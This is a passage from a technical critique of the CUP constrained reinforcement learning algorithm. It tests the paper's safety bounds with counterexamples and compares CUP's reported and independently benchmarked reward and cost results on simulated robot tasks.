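Theorem 1 limits the increase to at most $0.25+0.037\approx0.29$, but the true increase is 0.5, so the bound fails. Other choices of $p$ and $q$ make the limit even lower. CPO's bound holds because it adds a penalty of 1 to the surrogate, which gives a limit of 1.25.

Theorem 1 can fail even when the update is small. Suppose the new policy goes to the second state with probability 0.1 and takes the costly action there 55% of the time. The true increase in cost is 0.0275, which exceeds Theorem 1's bound of about 0.0253. The version Yang and colleagues published in the NeurIPS proceedings uses the same definition of $\Delta_t$, so the example applies to it as well.

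### Propositions 1 to 3

The propositions turn Theorem 1 into something closer to an algorithm. Proposition 1 gives a lower limit on the change in reward, and Proposition 2 gives an upper limit on the change in cost:

$$J^c(\pi)-J^c(\pi_k)\le\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\lambda}_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\hat A_c(s,a)+2\iota\,\epsilon_c\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\Big],$$

$$\iota=\frac{\tilde\gamma\,\big(\gamma\lambda(|S|-1)+1\big)}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma\lambda)},$$

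where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\hat A_c$ is the GAE estimate. (Yang and colleagues take absolute values inside the expectation when they define $\epsilon_c$, which can make it larger than CPO's. In the example both are 0.5.) Proposition 3 replaces the average of $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ with the square root of half the average KL divergence, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. The square roots in CUP's two steps come from this.

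In the three-state example, $\iota$ is about 0.186 and Proposition 2 allows an increase of 0.44, again less than 0.5.

The propositions also omit a factor from the penalty, which accounts for part of that shortfall. Theorem 1 sums the error over all $t$, which should contribute another factor of $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. Restoring it raises the limit in the example to 0.60, which no longer contradicts the true value. But raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 lowers the limit to 0.33, so the corrected penalty still fails.

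The surrogate in Proposition 2 has a related fault. If the value estimate is exact, later residuals average to zero under the old policy, and the GAE estimate has the same expectation as the true advantage. The proposition weights these advantages by $d^\lambda$ and multiplies by 5.95 (at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$), whereas CPO weights them by $d^{\pi_k}$ and multiplies by 100. At $\lambda=1$, Proposition 2 counts only the first action of each episode, and its penalty is zero. The predicted cost increase would therefore be zero for a policy that behaves as before on the first step and recklessly afterwards.

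### The number of states

Even if the propositions were true, they would be of little use for the tasks on which Yang and colleagues tested CUP. For the same $\epsilon_c$ and the same average distance between policies, CUP's penalty divided by CPO's is

$$(1-\lambda)\big(1+\gamma\lambda(|S|-1)\big).$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, CUP's penalty exceeds CPO's once there are 22 states, and with 1,000 states it is about 47 times as large. Restoring the missing factor makes CUP's penalty larger from two states upwards. A simulated robot has continuous positions and velocities, so $|S|$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the cost.

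The number of states, $|S|$, enters the bound through a lemma that limits the distance between the two $\lambda$-weighted distributions. Its proof sums the distance between the policies over all states, then replaces the sum with $|S|$ times the distance in a single state. This is valid only if the policies differ by the same amount in every state. The lemma doesn't need $|S|$, because the distance between the $\lambda$-weighted distributions is $(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ times the distance between the ordinary ones, by the mixture formula, and CPO's analysis bounds the ordinary distance without using $|S|$.

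In the February 2022 preprint, the number of states had the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues had $|1-2\gamma\lambda|S||A||$ in the denominator of the penalty, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so a larger problem generally had a tighter bound. The penalty would have been zero for a continuous robot task, but in the later version the bound guarantees nothing for such a task.

The preprint also claimed to improve on CPO's bound by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. The NeurIPS paper says only that its bound matches CPO's when $\lambda=0$.

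The earlier claim was false. In one counterexample, $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=0$, and the old policy again goes straight to the end state. The new policy goes to a second state and stays there forever, incurring a cost of 1 at every step, where the old policy would have incurred none. The true increase in cost is $0.99/0.01=99$, but the preprint's bound allows only 1.98. CPO's bound allows 198.

### Theorem 2 and the safety margin

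Theorem 2 is the safety guarantee itself. Let $\chi_k$ be the average KL divergence between the old policy and the intermediate policy, and write $G=\sqrt{2\chi_k}\;\iota/(1-\tilde\gamma)$. The theorem limits both the loss of reward and the excess cost after one update:

$$J(\pi_k)-J(\pi_{k+1})\le\alpha_k\,G\,\epsilon_r,\qquad J^c(\pi_{k+1})-b\le\beta_k\,G\,\epsilon_c ,$$

where $\epsilon_r$ is the counterpart of $\epsilon_c$ for reward. With 1,000 states, $\chi_k=0.01$, $\beta_k=1$ and the usual $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the permitted excess is about $66{,}000\,\epsilon_c$. CPO's bound permits about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$ at the same divergence.

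The proof assumes that the old policy is feasible, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. It uses this assumption to show that the projected policy is no further from the old policy than the intermediate one was. This step relies on a version of Pythagoras's theorem for KL divergence, in which projecting a point onto a convex set moves it closer to every member of the set. An old policy that is over the limit is outside the set, so the guarantee does not apply when a correction is most needed. The step also requires the projection to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{k+1/2})$. Algorithm 1 minimises the reverse divergence, although OmniSafe's version uses the right direction.

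A more basic problem is that Theorem 2 permits a larger violation as $\beta$ grows and guarantees no violation at $\beta=0$. A larger $\beta$ widens the projection's safety margin, so it should make the policy safer. The appendix never derives the theorem's dependence on $\beta$. Proposition 2 contains no $\beta$, but the proof cites it as if the penalty were multiplied by $\beta_k$. The proof introduces $\alpha_k$ into the reward bound in the same way.

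If Proposition 2 were true, combining it with the projection's condition would give

$$J^c(\pi_{k+1})\le b+\Big(\frac{\sqrt2\,\iota\,\epsilon_c}{1-\tilde\gamma}-\beta_k\Big)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1})\big]} .$$

Here $\beta$ has a minus sign, and a large enough margin rules out any violation. Setting $\beta=0$ removes the margin. In the three-state example with a limit of 0.3, a projection without a margin would accept the new policy because its estimated cost is 0.25, although its actual cost is 0.5. Yang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion in a remark, inferring that CUP becomes safe in the long run as $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ go to zero.

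The reward part of the proof also has a gap, because it drops the final policy's expected advantage from the inequality as though it could not be negative. The reward step ensures a positive estimated gain only for the intermediate policy, and the projection can undo some or all of that gain.

### What survives

At $\lambda=0$, the faulty terms vanish, $\iota$ no longer depends on the number of states, and Propositions 1 and 2 become CPO's bounds. These bounds are correct, but Achiam and colleagues had already published them in 2017.

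CPO's bound also covers more uses of GAE than Yang and colleagues suggest. If the value network is exact, GAE has the correct expectation for every $\lambda$, so CPO's surrogate and penalty apply unchanged. The difficult case is an inexact value network, which makes GAE biased. Theorem 1 could address this case because it allows any function in place of $V_c$, but the propositions assume the exact value function, so even corrected versions would not account for the bias.

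The errors matter less for CUP as a practical method. Algorithm 1 omits the $\beta$ margin and never computes $\iota$ or $\epsilon_c$. The factor of 5.95 appears in its loss, but only multiplied by $\nu$, which training adjusts. The gradient of the cost term still points towards less costly actions, and the KL term still discourages large changes. These are reasonable grounds for trying the algorithm, but they do not bound how far its cost can exceed $b$.

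## How well does CUP perform in its own paper and in later benchmarks?

In the 2022 experiments, CUP earned more reward than CPO on eight of nine tasks and more than PPO-Lagrangian on eight of nine. Most of that lead disappears in later benchmarks, probably in part because the 2022 versions of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were weak.

### The 2022 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested CUP on nine simulated robot tasks. Four limit a robot's speed. In a fifth, Humanoid-Circle, a humanoid robot does the same kind of circle task that Achiam and colleagues used. The other four come from Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues released at OpenAI. In these, a simple robot (a "Point" that turns and moves, or a "Car" with two driven wheels) must reach a series of goals or press a series of buttons while avoiding hazards.

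The Safety Gym runs lasted 500 iterations, or 2.5 million steps. The table gives mean return (total reward per episode) and then mean cost. According to the paper's tables, both are averages over ten seeds (separate training runs).

| Task | Limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,030 / 120.8 | 1,012 / 112.5 | 1,663 / 101.3 | 1,744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper | 83 | 876 / 76.6 | 1,010 / 83.3 | 1,688 / 102.3 | 2,026 / 80.0 |
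| Swimmer | 24.5 | 18.8 / 42.1 | 35.6 / 54.9 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 33.4 / 23.3 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 327 / 26.1 | 322 / 22.9 | 543 / 20.0 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 238 / 43.6 | 243 / 41.2 | 713 / 47.7 | 769 / 48.2 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 21.3 / 39.0 | 16.2 / 21.8 | 12.5 / 34.7 | 23.7 / 24.7 |
| PointButton | 25 | 17.7 / 69.6 | 4.7 / 30.4 | 8.4 / 18.6 | 19.5 / 26.7 |
| CarGoal | 25 | 33.0 / 30.5 | 19.9 / 29.6 | 17.7 / 25.5 | 27.4 / 30.8 |
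| CarButton | 25 | 5.8 / 93.9 | 0.4 / 16.2 | 9.5 / 19.6 | 12.1 / 29.4 |

CUP was the only algorithm whose mean cost stayed under the limit on all of the first five tasks. It also had the highest return on four of them. On Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian and PCPO had higher returns, but their costs were more than twice the limit. CUP's cost on Humanoid was just under the limit of 20, at 19.91 with a spread of 0.36, so some runs probably ended above it.

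CUP did worse on safety in Safety Gym, where its mean cost exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. The excess is within the spread between runs on PointButton, but several times the spread on CarGoal and CarButton. Yang and colleagues conclude that CUP significantly outperforms every baseline except on CarGoal, but their comparison includes policies that exceed the cost limit. Among algorithms whose mean cost was within the limit, CUP had the highest return only on PointGoal, while FOCOPS had the highest on both Button tasks. On CarGoal, the only algorithm within the limit was TRPO-Lagrangian, a relative of PPO-Lagrangian that uses a hard KL limit instead of clipping. It earned a return of 17.8 at a cost of 23.0.

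The paper also contradicts itself in a few places. The caption to the Safety Gym learning curves gives 3 seeds, not 10. In the text, Yang and colleagues report a PointButton return of 21.27 "within the safety region", but their table lists 19.52, with a cost above the limit. They also say CPO's cost on CarGoal was higher than CUP's, though CPO's was slightly lower. Perhaps they reran some experiments and didn't update everything. So a difference of a point or two on these tasks is not reliable evidence for either algorithm.

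Yang and colleagues also varied CUP's settings. They report that it learned safe policies stably on the Swimmer task with cost limits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They also report stable returns for different values of $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, with cost fluctuating around the limit. This suggests that CUP can keep cost near the limit, though cost still exceeds it some of the time.

In the same tests, $\nu$ stayed at zero while cost was under the limit, most clearly on the Ant, Humanoid and Hopper tasks. Both CUP and PPO-Lagrangian reduce to PPO when their multipliers are zero, yet CUP beat PPO-Lagrangian by some of its widest margins on these three tasks. CUP's cost step changes the policy only when $\nu$ is positive, so some of the gap may come from differences in code or settings.

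### Were the baselines at full strength?

Yang and colleagues used the official code for FOCOPS, but based CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on Safety Starter Agents, an OpenAI code release. There are two reasons to think that using this release made CUP look better than it should.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian nearly always met the limit in Zhang and colleagues' speed-limit experiments. In the CUP paper, CPO exceeded it on three of four such tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on all four, though by only 0.3 on the Hopper. On the Ant, with nearly the same limit, CPO earned a reward of 1,406 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but 1,030 in the CUP paper. Their FOCOPS earned 1,830 on that task, more than the 1,744 CUP earned in its own paper.

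The other reason is that Ji and colleagues tested OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents directly against their own versions of the same algorithms, measuring reward as a percentage of what PPO gets without a constraint. On the Humanoid, OpenAI's CPO reached 5% and its PPO-Lagrangian 7%, against 71% and 72% for the new versions. On the Hopper, the figures were 35% and 29%, against 73% and 58%. In the CUP paper, CUP's return on these two robots was 2.0 to 3.3 times that of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. On four navigation tasks, OpenAI's CPO got more reward than the new version, but its costs were two to nearly four times the limit, which fits CPO's high costs in the table above.

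FOCOPS is the fairer comparison because its original code did about as well as the new version, or better, on the speed-limit tasks. CUP's return was 5% higher than FOCOPS's on Ant, 8% higher on Humanoid-Circle, and about 20% higher on Hopper and Swimmer, where FOCOPS also exceeded the limit. On Humanoid, CUP's return was nearly double, but with a spread of 266 around a mean of 1,067.

### Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe

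Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium as a successor to Safety Gym, which depended on a software package that was no longer supported after 2021. The new benchmark adds robots and tasks, including speed limits. SafePO, the library released with it, includes 16 algorithms. Several later papers use OmniSafe for their baselines instead. The three CUP authors who worked on SafePO also worked on Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, so they had no obvious reason to run CUP badly.

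The next table shows SafePO's results on the six speed-limit tasks and on the four navigation tasks that also appear in the CUP paper. The first number is reward as a share of unconstrained PPO's. The second is cost as a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation.

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant speed | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.94 |
| HalfCheetah speed | 0.40 / 0.23 | 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.17 |
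| Hopper speed | 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.21 |
| Humanoid speed | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.80 |
| Swimmer speed | 0.51 / 0.82 | 0.57 / 1.11 | 0.59 / 0.96 |
| Walker2d speed | 0.39 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| PointGoal | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.46 / 0.73 |
| PointButton | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.22 / 1.32 | 0.18 / 1.26 |
| CarGoal | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.19 / 0.63 |
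| CarButton | 0.08 / 1.75 | 0.01 / 0.47 | 0.04 / 5.50 |

CUP does well on the six speed-limit tasks. It met the limit on all of them, and its reward was the highest or tied for highest of the three algorithms on four. But the differences in reward are small. CUP and CPO earned the same reward on the Hopper, and CUP earned slightly less than both other algorithms on the Humanoid.

Navigation is harder for all three algorithms. CUP exceeded the cost limit on nine of the benchmark's 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian on six and CPO on twelve. Some of CUP's violations were large, with costs of 5.5 times the limit on CarButton, 5.2 times on the Button task with a racing car, and 3.8 times when the racing car had to push a box.

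Among results within the limit, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward of the three algorithms on nine navigation tasks, CUP on five and CPO on four. All three exceeded the limit on the remaining two. A few of these wins are meaningless, such as PPO-Lagrangian's on CarButton, where it earned 1% of PPO's reward. Ji and colleagues give no spreads in this table, so a rerun could easily reverse the close results.

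### Comparisons by other groups

*CSPO*, from a group at the University of Luxembourg, has the most detailed recent results. The group used OmniSafe to run CUP and ten other baselines on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds, a limit of 25 and ten million steps per run. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results over the last 100 of 500 epochs.

On the Ant task, CUP had a return of 2,840 and a cost of 26.6, which is over the limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had higher returns (3,134 and 3,056) and stayed under the limit (24.3 and 19.6). On PointButton, CUP had a return of 3.6 and a cost of 30.1, compared with 9.1 and 24.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.0 and 25.0 for CPO. On both tasks, the 95% confidence interval for CUP's return doesn't overlap with those of the other two algorithms. CUP's excess cost is less certain, because its confidence intervals for cost include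 25.

The same experiments measured how long each algorithm took to get back under the limit after a violation. CUP was slower than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks. It took 21 epochs against 14 on the Ant, and 38 against 9 on the Swimmer. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so CUP's typical recovery on the Swimmer took about 770,000 steps. CUP was faster on CarButton and on the Humanoid, where it also had fewer violations (36 against 140). Across all nine tasks, CUP had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on five and more on four.

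The multiplier's learning rate may explain much of the slow recovery. It was 0.01 for CUP but 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian and CSPO. FOCOPS also used 0.01, and either it or CUP was the slowest of the six algorithms on seven tasks in this test. The group found that PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to this learning rate, but did not vary it for CUP.

Results on two tasks, Hopper and Swimmer, support the idea behind CUP's separate steps. While returning to safety on these tasks, CUP kept roughly all of its reward, whereas PPO-Lagrangian lost almost a fifth. On six of the other seven tasks, neither algorithm lost more than about 3%, and on CarButton both lost about 15%.

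Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) proposed IP3O in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. IP3O rewards a policy for staying below the cost limit and gradually turns that reward into a penalty as cost rises. They also used OmniSafe's version of CUP, and trained for 2.5 million steps with a cost limit of 25 on speed-limit, navigation and "Bullet" tasks, a third set of simulated environments. They report that IP3O had the lowest violations overall on the speed-limit and Bullet tasks. They plot CUP's results but don't give numerical scores for it or state the number of seeds, so readers can learn little from the paper about how CUP compares with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian.

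Researchers have more reason to tune their own algorithm carefully than to tune its rivals. The Luxembourg group set CSPO's main parameter to 0.85 for speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for navigation, and Hazra and colleagues used a different value of their algorithm's main parameter for each of their three sets of tasks. *KFCPO* (2025), which calls CUP state of the art, ran every baseline at OmniSafe's default settings. Yang and colleagues had the same incentive when they tested CUP in 2022. These later papers also all use OmniSafe's implementation of CUP, so a flaw in it would affect all of them.

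*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) contains the closest thing to a neutral test of CUP. It added CUP, FOCOPS and a penalty method called P3O to check whether CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were the only algorithms that violated the cost limit. Each algorithm was tested on the three levels of FormulaOne, a driving simulation, with three seeds, a million steps and a cost limit of 25. The three added algorithms all met the limit on the first level, but every run exceeded it on the second. On the third, mean costs were 27.6 for FOCOPS, 33.0 for CUP and 58.7 for P3O. No algorithm completed even one stage of the route, so these costs don't show which is safer.

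None of these comparisons reruns the 2022 experiments with the original code. CUP is still a common baseline. In November 2026, for example, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* used it on four navigation tasks.

### Beyond simulated robots

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of OmniSafe's algorithms on simulated industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power generators and managing stock in a supply chain. The eight included CPO and FOCOPS but not CUP.

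*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), which shares some authors with the CUP paper, including Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, applied constrained reinforcement learning to a chatbot. It used a Lagrangian version of PPO, rather than CUP, to train the chatbot to be helpful while keeping a measure of harm under a limit.
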